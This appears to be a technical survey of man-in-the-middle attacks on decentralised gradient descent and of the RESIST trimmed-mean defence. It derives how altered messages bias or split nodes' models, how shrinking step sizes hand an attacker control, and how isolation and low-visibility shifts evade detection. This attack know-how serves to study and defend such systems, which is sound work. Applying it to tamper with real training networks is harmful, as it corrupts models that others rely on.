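# Man-in-the-middle attacks on decentralised gradient-based learning, and robust consensus methods that resist them

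## Decentralised training and tampering with messages in transit

Decentralised learning trains one machine-learning model on data spread across many machines, without a central server. Each machine, or node, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model. It exchanges model parameters with the few nodes it is directly linked to, averages the parameters it receives into its own copy, and adjusts the result to fit its own data. After enough rounds, the copies are close to a single model that reflects all the data. Engineers use decentralised learning for sensor networks, smart grids and robot swarms, where privacy or limited bandwidth prevents pooling the data and a server would be a single point of failure.

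The exchanges are also vulnerable. A man-in-the-middle attacker sits on the link between two machines and changes messages in transit. Both machines work correctly, but the receiver averages a false model into its own and passes on the corrupted result in the next round. Fang, Dixit and colleagues (2025) believe their paper, *RESIST*, is the first to study this attack in learning without a server. They also proposed a defence, the RESIST algorithm, in which each node discards extreme values before averaging.

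In *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) use "distributed" for systems with a coordinating server and "decentralised" for systems without one. They warn that other authors treat the words as synonyms or swap their meanings.

### Empirical risk minimisation over a network

A model is a list of d numbers, w, such as the weights of a neural network. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model w does on one data sample z. If samples come from a probability distribution P, the best model is the one with the lowest expected loss on a fresh sample, a quantity known as the statistical risk:

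R(w) = E_P[ℓ(w, z)]

In practice nobody knows P. What people have is a finite set of samples z_1, …, z_N, so they minimise the average loss on those instead:

f(w) = (1/N) Σ_n ℓ(w, z_n)

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). An algorithm may stop short of the ERM solution, a gap that more computation closes. The ERM solution may also differ from the model that minimises the statistical risk, and closing that gap takes more data.

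Now spread the data over M nodes with N samples each. Node j can compute only its own average loss, f_j. Decentralised ERM gives every node its own model w_j and asks the network to

minimise (1/M) Σ_j f_j(w_j), subject to w_i = w_j for all i and j.

The constraint requires the nodes to reach consensus on one set of parameters. Without it, each node would minimise its own f_j independently. The best shared set is the one that a server holding all MN samples would have found. Cooperation reduces the error from finite data: for well-behaved losses, this error shrinks like 1/√(MN) with pooled data and like 1/√N for a node on its own, so with a hundred nodes it could be about ten times smaller.

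In a toy example, two nodes want to estimate a single number w. The loss for each reading z is ½(w − z)², so the best w is the mean of the readings. Node 1's readings average 0 and node 2's average 2. Up to constants, their average losses are f_1(w) = ½w² and f_2(w) = ½(w − 2)². Working alone, the nodes would estimate 0 and 2, but the correct joint estimate is 1.

### Decentralised gradient descent

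The standard method for this problem is decentralised gradient descent (DGD). In round t, node j computes

w_j(t+1) = Σ_i W_ji w_i(t) − h∇f_j(w_j(t))

The sum runs over all M nodes. The step size h is a small positive number. W is the mixing matrix, an M × M table in which W_ji is the weight node j gives to node i's model; it is zero unless i is j or has a link to j. The gradient ∇f_j points in the direction where node j's loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers that loss. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, break the round into three steps: compute the local gradient, compute the weighted average over the neighbourhood, and subtract h times the gradient from that average. The first two can run in parallel.

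Even with no attacker, DGD with a fixed step size does not converge exactly to the solution. If every node already held the right answer, averaging would change nothing, but the individual gradients ∇f_j are generally not zero there (only their sum is), so the next step would push the nodes apart again. In the toy case, with all four mixing weights equal to ½ and h = 0.1, the nodes settle at about 0.91 and 1.09, whose mean is the exact solution, 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, the error falls geometrically until it reaches a level proportional to h/(1 − β), where β is the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value. β is close to 1 when the network mixes information slowly. Step sizes that shrink over time remove this leftover error but slow convergence.

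### Mixing matrices and the plain average

The toy case produced the correct mean because W had a property that is easy to lose. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A matrix is row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and every row sums to one, and doubly stochastic if every column also sums to one.

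Row j lists the weights that node j uses, so a row sum of one just means that node j takes a proper average. Column i lists the weights that all nodes give to node i, so its sum measures node i's total influence on the next round. Averaging the models after one round of mixing gives

(1/M) Σ_j Σ_i W_ji w_i = (1/M) Σ_i (Σ_j W_ji) w_i

The bracket on the right is the column sum, so the result equals the old average for all possible models only if every column sums to one.

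In a variant of the toy network, node 1 still uses weights of ½ and ½, but node 2 gives node 1 only ¼ and keeps ¾ for itself. The rows of the weight matrix sum to one, but the columns sum to ¾ and 1¼. If the nodes start at 0 and 2 and average without any gradient steps, they hold 1 and 1.5 after one round, so their mean has risen from 1 to 1.25. They eventually agree on 4/3. In general, repeated mixing with one row-stochastic matrix, in a network where information can reach every node from every other, brings the nodes to a weighted average Σ_i π_i w_i(0), where the weights π solve πᵀW = πᵀ and sum to one. In this example they are ⅓ and ⅔. The weights π_i are all equal if and only if the matrix is doubly stochastic, a fact about Markov chains restated in *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021).

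The bias carries over to the gradient steps. With these weights and h = 0.1, DGD settles at roughly 1.18 and 1.41. As h shrinks, both nodes approach 4/3, which minimises ⅓f_1 + ⅔f_2 rather than the objective of the ERM problem the network's owners posed. No choice of step size corrects this.

Making the columns sum to one is fairly easy when links run both ways. Two neighbours i and j can each give the other a weight equal to the smaller of 1/d_i and 1/d_j, where d is a node's number of neighbours, and each node keeps the remaining weight for itself. The matrix is then symmetric, so its columns sum to one because its rows do. This is much harder with one-way links. Any node can make its own row sum to one, for example by giving weight 1/(1 + d) to itself and to each of its d incoming neighbours, as *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic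 Networks* (2025) suggests, but making its column sum to one requires knowing which nodes receive its messages.

Discarding messages has the same effect as a one-way link. If node j distrusts node i's message and moves the message's weight to its own model, row j still sums to one. But column i loses W_ji and column j gains it, so those columns no longer sum to one unless i drops j's message in the same round. Liang, Song and Yuan (2025), in *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs*, include discarding malicious messages among their examples of cases where only row-stochastic mixing is possible. They point out that when the matrix also changes from round to round, the final weights depend on future matrices, so the nodes cannot estimate the weights and correct for them. Their method recovers the plain average by resetting the weight of each node's starting value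 to 1/M after every exchange, but it relies on messages arriving unaltered.

Much of the theory relies on doubly stochastic matrices. *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking* (2026) still assumes them. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) notes that filters borrowed from server-based learning often destroy double stochasticity and leave the honest nodes in severe disagreement. That work avoids the problem by clipping messages symmetrically, so that the corrections on each honest link cancel in pairs. An attacker who altered only one direction of a link would break this cancellation.

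Unequal weights can help when some nodes deserve more influence, perhaps because they hold more data. Liu and colleagues show that a row-stochastic matrix designed to give those nodes more influence can yield faster convergence than a doubly stochastic one. Under attack, however, the weights depend on which messages the filter happened to keep rather than on anyone's design.

### The link attack

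Fang and colleagues describe the network as a directed graph and divide time into slots, each with one communication round or one computation. In slot t the attacker selects a set of links. If node i sends the message m_ij(t) to node j over a selected link, node j receives

m'_ij(t) = m_ij(t) + ζ_ij(t)

where ζ_ij(t) can be anything at all, and may or may not depend on the true message. Writing the change as a sum costs the attacker nothing. To replace m by any other vector, take ζ to be the difference. The receiver cannot tell which links the attacker has selected.

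The attacker can alter at most b incoming links at each node in each slot, where b is the attack budget. It can choose a completely different set of links in the next slot.

Suppose b = 1 and node j has neighbours u and v. At time t_1 the attacker alters the link from u to j, so j receives m_uj(t_1) + ζ_uj(t_1) from u and the true message from v. At time t_2 the attacker moves to the link from v, so j receives the true message from u and m_vj(t_2) + ζ_vj(t_2) from v. For example, if u and v both hold models near 1, j might receive 9 from u and 1 from v at t_1, then 1 from u and −7 from v at t_2. If j had responded to the 9 by permanently cutting off u, it would have lost an honest neighbour and still received the −7. Santoro and Widmayer (2007), in *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults*, make the general point that a receiver can learn to distrust a link if the fault stays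 there, but detecting a fault that moves does not help with later ones.

Fang and colleagues let the set of attacked links change over time because treating every link the attacker ever touches as permanently bad could leave a node with no trusted neighbours. This would happen if a node had five neighbours and the attacker targeted each link in turn. In the example, that treatment would mean a budget of 2, although j never receives more than one false message at a time. The proofs do not require the set to stay fixed, but Fang and colleagues do not claim that a moving attack does more damage than the worst fixed one.

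The budget b applies per node, so in a network of 100 nodes, b = 1 allows up to 100 altered messages per round, one at each receiver. *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2014) studies moving link faults among honest nodes, but its budget counts altered links across the whole network, so a budget of one allows only one false message per round. Its adversary also knows every node's state, every message and the algorithm. The earlier limit closest to b is in *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus Under Link Failures* (Schmid, Weiss and Keidar), which caps the faulty links at each process in each round, with separate caps for incoming and outgoing links. Fang and colleagues cap only incoming links. An attacker with b = 1 can therefore alter every message that one node u sends, since each receiver gets only one false message,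 and u's data then never reach the rest of the network.

### Honest nodes and bad nodes

Most research on attacks against decentralised learning assumes that the attacker takes over whole nodes rather than altering messages in transit. This is called a Byzantine attack, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. A captured node can send anything to anyone, and its data and computations are useless to the others. Liu, Tang and Mei (2025), in *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks*, note that attacks on links have received much less attention and pose a distinct problem, because an honest node's message may reach one neighbour intact and another altered.

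In the link attack, every node is honest and every dataset is intact. The attacker can alter only the terms W_ji w_i(t) in the DGD update, which come from other nodes. The node's own model and the step −h∇f_j(w_j(t)) never travel over a link, so the attacker cannot alter the gradient computation. However, the node computes a correct gradient at its current model, which earlier false messages may have distorted.

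The standard for success is also higher when all nodes are honest and only the links are attacked. When some nodes are bad, researchers generally accept that the network cannot solve the ERM problem over all M nodes, and aim to solve it over the honest nodes' data instead. A link attacker corrupts no node's data, so the network should still aim to solve the full problem, including the data of a node whose outgoing messages never arrive intact.

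### Rewriting one attack as the other

Fang and colleagues show that a fixed set of bad nodes is a special case of the link model. At most b of the M nodes are bad, and r is the number of honest nodes.

1. Treat each bad node as an honest one whose outgoing links the attacker alters in every round. Whatever the bad node sent now counts as a false message on a link. An honest node has at most b bad neighbours, so it has at most b altered incoming links, and the budget holds.
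2. Replace each bad node's loss f_j by a constant. Its gradient is then zero and it contributes nothing to the objective. What remains is (r/M) times the average loss over the honest nodes, plus a constant, and that has the same minimiser as the honest nodes' own ERM problem.
3. Require consensus only among the honest nodes.

RESIST has nodes filter their messages by trimmed averaging. Each honest node's update can then be written as an average of honest models alone, whatever the malicious nodes do. A convergence proof for attacks on links therefore also covers the honest nodes when a fixed set of nodes is malicious, if the network is well enough connected. Fang and colleagues call this embedding of one attack model in the other purely analytical, since it does not turn one physical network into another.

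The reverse translation fails because describing an altered link as a node attack requires treating some node as bad, most naturally the sender. If the attacker alters only one link in the whole network each round, but picks an outgoing link from a different node each time, then after M rounds a theory with a fixed set of bad nodes must count all M nodes as bad, leaving no honest nodes to protect. Santoro and Widmayer made this objection to models that attribute lost messages to faulty processors. Under such models, the entire system eventually counts as unusable, although almost every message gets through. The same problem arises even if the attacker never changes links. If the nodes form a ring and the attacker permanently alters the message each one receives from its left-hand neighbour, the budget is only b = 1, but every node is the source of an altered message.

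The gap between fixed and moving faults is known to be large for one problem, getting processors to agree on a common bit. Santoro and Widmayer study this problem on a hypercube, a network in which each of 2^d processors has d links. If d arbitrary faults per clock cycle all hit messages from one processor, the remaining processors can still agree. If the faults can move between processors, d/2 faults per cycle (rounded up) make agreement impossible even for a bare majority. With d = 10, that is five altered messages among the 10,240 that 1,024 processors can send in a cycle. Learning is a less demanding task, because models only have to draw closer together, while each processor in the theorem must make one irrevocable choice.

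## How altered messages displace ordinary decentralised gradient descent

In plain DGD, whatever an attacker adds to a message enters the receiver's model, scaled by the link's mixing weight. Fang and colleagues attribute DGD's failure under link attacks to the false data that build up this way over successive rounds of averaging. For simple losses, we can calculate the resulting error in a few lines of algebra.

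### A constant shift on one link

Extend the toy example to M nodes with losses f_j(w) = ½(w − a_j)², where a_j is the mean of node j's readings. The ERM solution is ā, the average of all the a_j, and node j's gradient is w_j − a_j. Let W be doubly stochastic. In every round the attacker adds the same number ζ to the message from node u to node v, which v weights by ω. Every other node updates as usual, while node v computes

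w_v(t+1) = Σ_i W_vi w_i(t) + ωζ − h(w_v(t) − a_v)

Now average all M updates. Since W is doubly stochastic, only the gradients and the shift can move the network mean w̄:

w̄(t+1) = w̄(t) − h(w̄(t) − ā) + ωζ/M

The mean comes to rest when the pull of the gradients cancels the push of the attacker, h(w̄ − ā) = ωζ/M, which gives

w̄ = ā + ωζ/(hM)

This is exact for these losses, whether or not the nodes agree. For five fully connected nodes that weight everything equally (M = 5, ω = 0.2), with h = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the displacement is 0.2/(0.1 × 5) = 0.4. If the mean starts at ā, it moves by 0.04 in the first round. The gradients undo a tenth of the accumulated error per round, so the error reaches about 0.26 after ten rounds and levels off at 0.4.

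*Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects* (Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2008) derives the same equation for rounding rather than an attack. The nodes round every model down to a multiple of 1/Q to save bandwidth, so the network mean takes an ordinary gradient step minus the average of the rounding errors. These errors do not cancel over time because rounding down always errs in the same direction. Unlike ζ, however, each rounding error is bounded by 1/Q.

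### What makes the displacement larger

The displacement is proportional to ζ, so a shift of 1,000 in the example moves the mean by 400. Anand and Bastianello (2025), in *Security of Distributed Gradient Descent Against Byzantine Agents*, reach a similar conclusion for a malicious node that adds a bias to what it sends. They model DGD with quadratic losses as a linear system driven by the bias, and place a monitor at one node that raises an alarm if that node's model keeps changing too much from round to round. The damage is bounded if the attacker's total injected energy is bounded. They prove that without this limit on energy, the damage is unbounded whenever the monitor is at a different node from the attacker. Such a monitor would also miss the constant shift once the mean has settled at its wrong value, because the models then stop changing.

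A smaller step size makes the final error larger, since h is in the denominator. The attacker adds the same shift in every round, but the gradient steps correct less of it. With h = 0.01 the displacement in the example is 4, and with h = 0.001 it is 40. The error also takes longer to build up. After 100 rounds from a correct start, it is 0.4 with h = 0.1, about 2.5 with h = 0.01 and about 3.8 with h = 0.001. A small step size also makes the attack easier to hide, because a shift of 0.01 with h = 0.001 eventually does the same damage as a shift of 1 with h = 0.1.

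Shifts on several links add up. If the attacker has a budget of b = 1 and uses it at all five nodes, the displacement in the example is five times as large, ωζ/h = 2. This formula does not depend on the number of nodes, so adding honest nodes does not weaken an attack whose budget applies per node.

The quadratic losses are a favourable case because their gradients grow as the model moves away from the data. For any differentiable losses, the mean can rest only where the gradients of all the nodes sum to ωζ/h. If no node's gradient can exceed 1 in size, as with losses that grow only linearly, the five gradients in the example sum to at most 5, and the mean has no resting point when ζ is above 2.5. With ζ = 3, the mean drifts by at least 0.02 per round for as long as training lasts.

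Without a filter, more averaging increases the displacement, because each round brings in another false message. RESIST works in cycles of J rounds, with J − 1 rounds of averaging and then one gradient step. If the averaging were unfiltered, each cycle would push the mean by (J − 1)ωζ/M before the gradients pulled it back once, and the displacement just before each gradient step would settle at (J − 1)ωζ/(hM). With J = 4, the displacement in the example would be 1.2 just before the step and 1.08 just after it.

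Gradient tracking, a family of methods designed to remove DGD's leftover error, has a similar weakness. The nodes exchange running estimates of the network's average gradient as well as their models. Errors in those messages are never corrected against the data, so they accumulate. *A Robust Gradient Tracking Method for Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2020) shows that random noise on the exchanges makes the tracked gradient's variance grow to infinity, and proposes a variant that keeps it bounded. A constant shift is worse than noise. In the example, shifting the gradient messages on the link by 1 adds 0.04 to the average gradient estimate every round, and the network mean eventually drifts by about 0.04 per round without settling.

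### Replacing the message with a fixed value

An attacker may prefer to choose where the model ends up. Suppose it discards the message from u to v and delivers the same number c every time. This amounts to a shift of ζ(t) = c − w_u(t), which changes as u's model changes. The mean now rests where

h(w̄ − ā) = (ω/M)(c − w_u)

Here an approximation is needed, because the right-hand side contains u's own model rather than the mean. If the models are close together, w_u ≈ w̄, and solving for the mean gives

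w̄ ≈ (hā + (ω/M)c) / (h + ω/M)

The mean therefore settles near a weighted average of the right answer and the attacker's value c, with weights in the ratio h to ω/M. In the example, h is 0.1 and ω/M is 0.04, so c gets 0.04/0.14, or about 29%, of the weight. If u's model is g above the mean, the mean settles 0.29g below the value the formula gives. For the fully connected network with every a_j = 0 and c = 1, the exact mean is 0.293 and the formula gives 0.286. On a sparse network with very different data at each node, g could be much larger.

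Under this attack, the effect of the false value does not accumulate indefinitely, because the push weakens as u's model approaches c. But c can be any number, so the damage is still unbounded. Shrinking the step size now increases the weight on c, to 80% at h = 0.01 and about 98% at h = 0.001. Step sizes that decay to zero are a standard remedy for the leftover error of DGD, but here they give the attacker complete control of the model.

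Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove the corresponding result for a node that holds a constant value and ignores its neighbours. If the step sizes tend to zero, every other node converges to that constant. The proof does not cover the quadratic example, because it assumes bounded gradients and has nodes evaluate the gradient after averaging rather than before, but the formula has the same limit.

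The same reasoning applies to links as to nodes. A link that always delivers c to v acts like an extra node that sends c to v and receives nothing from any other node. Repeated mixing produces a weighted average, and a node that receives nothing, but whose value can reach every other node, ends up with all the weight. Only the gradient steps keep the honest nodes from converging to c, and a decaying step size shrinks those steps to zero. One altered link is therefore enough if v's model can reach the rest of the network.

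A constant message would be easy to spot, so the attackers in *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms* (2021) add artificial noise to the target value they send. They still steer the honest nodes' final models.

### Bias, disagreement and isolation

An attack can ruin the individual models without changing their mean, so the mean is only one measure of harm. An attack can also do damage while sending only plausible values.

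The harm calculated so far is bias, meaning that the network settles on the wrong model. This bias does not depend on heterogeneity. In the fully connected example, with ζ = 1 and every a_j = 0, all five nodes have the same loss and would find the right answer alone. Under attack, four settle at about 0.36 and the receiver v at about 0.55, so every node does worse by cooperating than it would alone.

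The gap between 0.36 and 0.55 is a second harm, lost agreement, which can occur even when the mean is unbiased. If the attacker adds ζ to a message arriving at one node and subtracts ζ from a message arriving at another, the two changes cancel and the mean stays at exactly 0, but the receivers settle at about +0.18ζ and −0.18ζ. With ζ = 100 they end up about 36 apart, and checking only the network mean would not reveal the error.

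Agreement can also fail because the models never settle. *Cybersecurity in Distributed and Fully-Decentralized Optimization* (2018) separates attacks that distort the solution from attacks that prevent convergence. It studies ADMM, in which nodes solve small local problems and then reconcile the answers. An attacker who injects a different error in each iteration can keep the mismatch between the nodes above the algorithm's stopping tolerance. Errors that average to zero are enough, and they are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a slower instability. If the mixing weights switch between two row-stochastic matrices with different weighted solutions, and each stays in use long enough, the nodes swing back and forth between the two solutions. An attacker who could influence which messages the nodes discard might cause such switching.

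Isolation is a different kind of attack, because the false values don't have to look false. Suppose four of the five nodes have a_j = 0 and the fifth has a_5 = 10, so the correct answer is 2. The attacker replaces everything node 5 sends with copies of node 1's current model. A budget of b = 1 is enough, and every message the other nodes receive is a plausible model. If those four nodes start at 0, they stay there, as though node 5 did not exist. Node 5 still receives the others' messages and settles at about 1.1.

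Blocking messages can do the same to larger groups. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) notes that blocked links can split even a well-connected network into parts that cannot reach the global optimum. Filters that remove outliers cannot fix this, because no method can recover data that never get through.

### When the false data are bounded

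Some methods come close to the right answer under tampering without discarding any messages, but they rely on a limit to how much the attacker changes them. By the displacement formula, if no shift exceeds Z, one altered link can move the mean by at most ωZ/(hM), so plain DGD reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. In the example, Z = 0.1 keeps the error within 0.04. Liu and colleagues therefore class bounded false-data injection as a weaker and more structured threat than arbitrary changes to messages.

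A small modification is to give all incoming messages less weight. *A Stochastic Gradient Tracking Algorithm for Decentralized Optimization With Inexact Communication* (2023) does this with a factor γ, to handle random noise rather than an attacker. A smaller γ reduces the final disagreement that the noise causes but makes the nodes converge to each other more slowly. Applied to DGD, the factor would reduce the displacement from ωζ/(hM) to γωζ/(hM). An attacker with no bound on ζ could divide its shift by γ to restore the original displacement.

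The strongest claims come from control theory. *Resilient Distributed Optimization Against Cyber-Attacks* (Gusrialdi and Qu, 2023) guarantees that every node ends close to the optimum under unknown but bounded attacks on the links and the local computations. The guarantee holds for any number of attacks and requires neither trusted links nor a densely connected network. *Resilient Design of Continuous-time Distributed Optimization Algorithm in the Presence of Cyber-attacks* (Iqbal, Qu and Gusrialdi, 2023) presents an algorithm that also reaches a small neighbourhood of the solution when attackers tamper with the communication channel.

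An earlier paper, Gusrialdi and Qu (2022), in *Cooperative Systems in Presence of Cyber-Attacks*, shows the mechanism for the simpler problem of agreeing on the average of the starting values. The nodes' values x evolve in continuous time as

dx/dt = −L(x − d)

where d is the attacker's injection and L is the Laplacian, a symmetric matrix that describes which nodes are linked. Each column of L sums to zero, so d cannot move the average at all. This is a substantial assumption about the attack. It means that a false value for node i reaches all of i's neighbours and also corrupts i's own feedback, so that the pushes cancel. A change to one message in one direction has no such counterpart, and moves the mean by ωζ/M every round.

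What remains is disagreement, and Gusrialdi and Qu suppress it with a second, virtual value z at each node:

dx/dt = −L(x − d) + βLz,  dz/dt = −Lz − βLx

For a constant d, setting both rates to zero gives Lx = Ld/(1 + β²). The disagreement is therefore 1 + β² times smaller than without z, or ten times smaller with β = 3. It is still proportional to d, so the injection must be bounded; the general proof also bounds how fast d changes. The nodes must send the extra values over separate channels, which in effect carry a second, encoded copy of each x. A receiver can decode that copy and compare it with the direct message to find an altered link. If the attacker also gets into the second network and learns how the two sets of values relate, it can destabilise the whole system.

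Gusrialdi and Qu defend the bound by arguing that an intelligent attacker would keep its changes small to avoid detection, and that a threshold check could easily reject enormous ones. Both arguments are reasonable for a power grid whose voltages have a known range. They are weaker for learning, where a small step size lets small shifts accumulate into a large error, and where honest models may differ so widely early in training that a tight threshold would reject them too.

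Even a finite bound on the injected data may not be enough if it is too large. *Resilient distributed resource allocation algorithm under false data injection attacks* (2022) treats a related problem, in which nodes divide up a resource at the lowest total cost. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of the best allocation only while the bound stays within a suitable range. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the bound.

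## How trimmed averaging filters altered messages

The methods above require the false data to be bounded, but an attacker has no reason to keep it within a bound. A node can impose a bound itself by discarding the most extreme values it receives before averaging the rest. If at most b of its incoming messages are false and it discards the b highest and b lowest values, any false value that remains lies between two honest values.

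### The trimmed mean

RESIST applies this idea to one model parameter at a time, a rule known as the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For each parameter, a node sorts the values from its n incoming neighbours, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest with its own value:

new value = (own value + sum of the n − 2b kept values) / (n − 2b + 1)

The node always keeps its own value, which never travels over a link.

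For example, if b = 1 and a node holds 2 and receives 1, 3, 4 and a false 100, it drops 1 and 100 and averages 2, 3 and 4 to get 3. A plain average would give 22. If the false value were a million instead, the trimmed mean would still be 3, but the plain average would rise to 200,002.

An attacker who knows the rule would send a less conspicuous value, such as 3.5. The node now drops 1 and 4, keeps the false value because it lies between them, and computes (2 + 3 + 3.5)/3, or about 2.83. Any false value of 1 or less gives a result of 2, and any false value of 4 or more gives 3, so the attacker can only move the result between 2 and 3. In general, with b = 1, the width of this interval is the gap between the largest and smallest honest messages divided by n − 1, so the attacker has less influence as the honest models become more similar.

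Trimming prevents the unbounded damage described in the previous section. In the example of five fully connected nodes with identical data, a constant shift of 1 on one link moved the mean of the nodes' models by 0.4 under plain DGD. If the nodes start at the right answer and use the trimmed mean with b = 1, the receiver drops the shifted message every time and no model moves.

The protection depends on b being large enough. If two of the four messages in the first example are false and the node receives 1, 3, 100 and 100, it drops only one of the false values, and its new value is 35. Tseng and Vaidya also count a link as faulty, and so towards the limit b, when its message never arrives, even though the receiver substitutes its own value for the missing one.

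Trimming can distort the result even when nobody is attacking, because a node always drops 2b values and cannot distinguish an honest node with unusual data from a false message. In the earlier isolation example, the best answer was 0 for four nodes' data and 10 for the fifth's, so the correct joint answer was 2. Suppose all five start at 2 and alternate trimmed averaging with gradient steps, with b = 1, h = 0.1 and no attacker. After the first gradient step the fifth node's value is the highest, so the other four drop it in every round. They drift to 0, and the fifth node settles at about 1.43.

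### The full RESIST loop

Each node needs to know the budget b, the step size h, the cycle length J and the number of time slots to run. It does not need a map of the network. One cycle of RESIST goes as follows:

1. Every node sends its current model to its outgoing neighbours.
2. Every node collects the models that arrive, some of which may be false.
3. Every node replaces its own model with the trimmed mean, one parameter at a time.
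4. The nodes repeat steps 1 to 3 until they have done J − 1 rounds. Each node then takes one gradient step on its own data, without communicating.

Fang and colleagues also calculate the communication, computation and memory that filtering requires. For a model of d parameters, a node with n incoming neighbours receives dn numbers per filtering round. Sorting them takes on the order of dn log n operations, which faster selection methods can reduce. The node must store all dn numbers while it filters, but it can reuse that memory each round, so storage does not grow with J. With a million parameters of four bytes each and 20 neighbours, a node receives 80 megabytes per round, or 400 megabytes per cycle if J = 6.

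Over 50 communication rounds, RESIST with J = 6 computes 10 gradients per node, while a method that takes a gradient step after every round computes 50. This saves time when gradients are slow to compute and RESIST needs no more rounds than the other method to reach the same accuracy. It saves little on a slow network where communication takes most of the time.

### Rewriting the update in terms of honest values

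The false 3.5 in the example lies five-sixths of the way from 1 to 4, so it equals ⅚ × 4 + ⅙ × 1. Substituting this into the trimmed mean gives

(2 + 3 + 3.5)/3 = ⅓ × 2 + ⅓ × 3 + 5/18 × 4 + 1/18 × 1

The right-hand side contains only honest values, and its weights sum to one. The node dropped the 4 and the 1, but both have weight in this equivalent form.

Lemma 3.4 of Fang and colleagues says that such a rewriting always exists. Fix one parameter k and list the values of all M nodes in a vector Ω(t). After a filtering round,

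Ω(t+1) = Y_k(t) Ω(t)

where Y_k(t) is a row-stochastic matrix with a zero for every altered link. The proof is mostly counting. Suppose b* of the messages into a node are false, with b* ≤ b, and s of them survive the trimming. The dropped values then include b* − s false ones. The node dropped b values from the top, so at least q = b − b* + s of those are honest, and the same holds at the bottom.

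If q = 0, the attacker used its whole budget and the node dropped every false message, so the kept values are all honest and the ordinary equal weights apply. If q is positive, we can choose q honest values from each of the dropped groups, top and bottom. Every kept value lies between the averages of these two sets, so a weighted average of the two can replace any false value that survived.

The honest values that the filter keeps need no replacement, but Fang and colleagues still transfer half of each one's weight to the dropped honest values. In the example, the weights on 2, 3, 4 and 1 become ⅓, ⅙, 7/18 and 1/9, and the result is still 2.83. This step comes from Vaidya's *Matrix Representation of Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012), which deals with bad nodes. Vaidya observed that many matrices describe the same update correctly, so a proof can use one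 with enough entries safely above zero in each row to show that information keeps spreading.

A false message can still affect the result when the altered link has a weight of zero, because the weights on the honest values depend on what the attacker sent. For example, changing the 3.5 to 3.9 would shift weight from the 1 to the 4. Under the lemma, the attacker can only influence how the honest values are weighted, which is a much weaker power than inserting any number.

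Fang and colleagues work through a round with five nodes, A to E, that hold 7, 5, 4, 2 and 2. The attacker changes B's message to A from 5 to 3, and C's message to E from 4 to 6. The filter removes neither false value. After the round the nodes hold 4, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 4, all within the original range. But the column sums of the equivalent matrix range from 0.87 to 1.13, and the network mean rises from 4 to 4.1. Without the attack, the same round of trimming would lower the mean to about 3.97.

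### Different weights for different parameters

The lemma gives a separate matrix for every parameter, because a node may drop a neighbour's value for one parameter and keep its value for another. Each parameter stays within the range of its honest values, and together these ranges form a box around the honest models. This box can be much larger than the convex hull of the honest models, which is the set of all weighted averages of whole models.

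Suppose a node holds a two-parameter model, (0.5, 0.5). Two honest neighbours send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker replaces a third message with (0, 0). With b = 1, the node keeps 0 for each parameter and averages it with its own 0.5, which gives (0.25, 0.25). The parameters of each of the three honest models add up to 1, so those of any weighted average of these models do too. The new model's parameters add up to 0.5, so it lies outside the hull even though it is inside the box.

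With three parameters this can happen without an attack. If a node holding (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) receives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it keeps 0 for every parameter and moves to (⅙, ⅙, ⅙). Parameters that work well together in each honest model may end up in a combination that no averaging of whole models would produce. The discrepancy shrinks as the honest models move closer together, because the box containing them shrinks too.

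### Filtered graphs and connectivity

Learning requires nodes to influence one another as well as keep every value within the honest range. A node that ignored all messages would stay within that range but learn nothing from the others. Trimming removes some of the links through which nodes influence one another.

Fang and colleagues use filtered graphs to describe what remains after filtering. A filtered graph is the network with exactly 2b incoming links removed at every node, to allow for b altered links and b honest messages that the filter may discard. Different choices of which links to remove give different filtered graphs. In every filtering round, the equivalent matrix Y_k(t) gives every link of at least one filtered graph a weight of at least β, a fixed positive number. This graph can differ between rounds and between parameters.

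RESIST relies on the assumption that every filtered graph contains a source component of more than one node. The source component is the set of nodes that have directed paths to all other nodes, so information from these nodes can still reach the whole network after the worst possible filtering.

An equivalent test is often easier to apply. The condition fails if the network contains two separate groups in which each member has at most 2b incoming links from outside its group. Removing those links leaves neither group with any incoming links from outside, so no node can reach both. If no such pair of groups exists, every filtered graph has a source component. Tseng and Vaidya prove a similar equivalence for their own link model, in which they remove up to f links anywhere in the network and then up to f more incoming links at each node, where f is their network-wide budget.

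The test implies that every node needs at least 2b + 1 incoming neighbours, since a node with only 2b could be isolated. But having many neighbours is not enough. In a network of two fully connected groups of 50 nodes, where each node also has two incoming links from the other group, every node has 51 incoming neighbours, yet the condition fails even at b = 1. If one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, the attacker can falsify one of the two outside messages at each node, and trimming removes the other.

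### Why a complete network needs M > 4b

In a complete network, where every node has a link to every other, the test reduces to a simple inequality. A node in a group of size g has M − g incoming links from outside. The filter can seal the group off only if this number is at most 2b, so g must be at least M − 2b. Two separate groups of this size fit into the network only if

2(M − 2b) ≤ M, which is the same as M ≤ 4b.

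The connectivity condition therefore holds exactly when M > 4b. With b = 1, RESIST needs at least five nodes.

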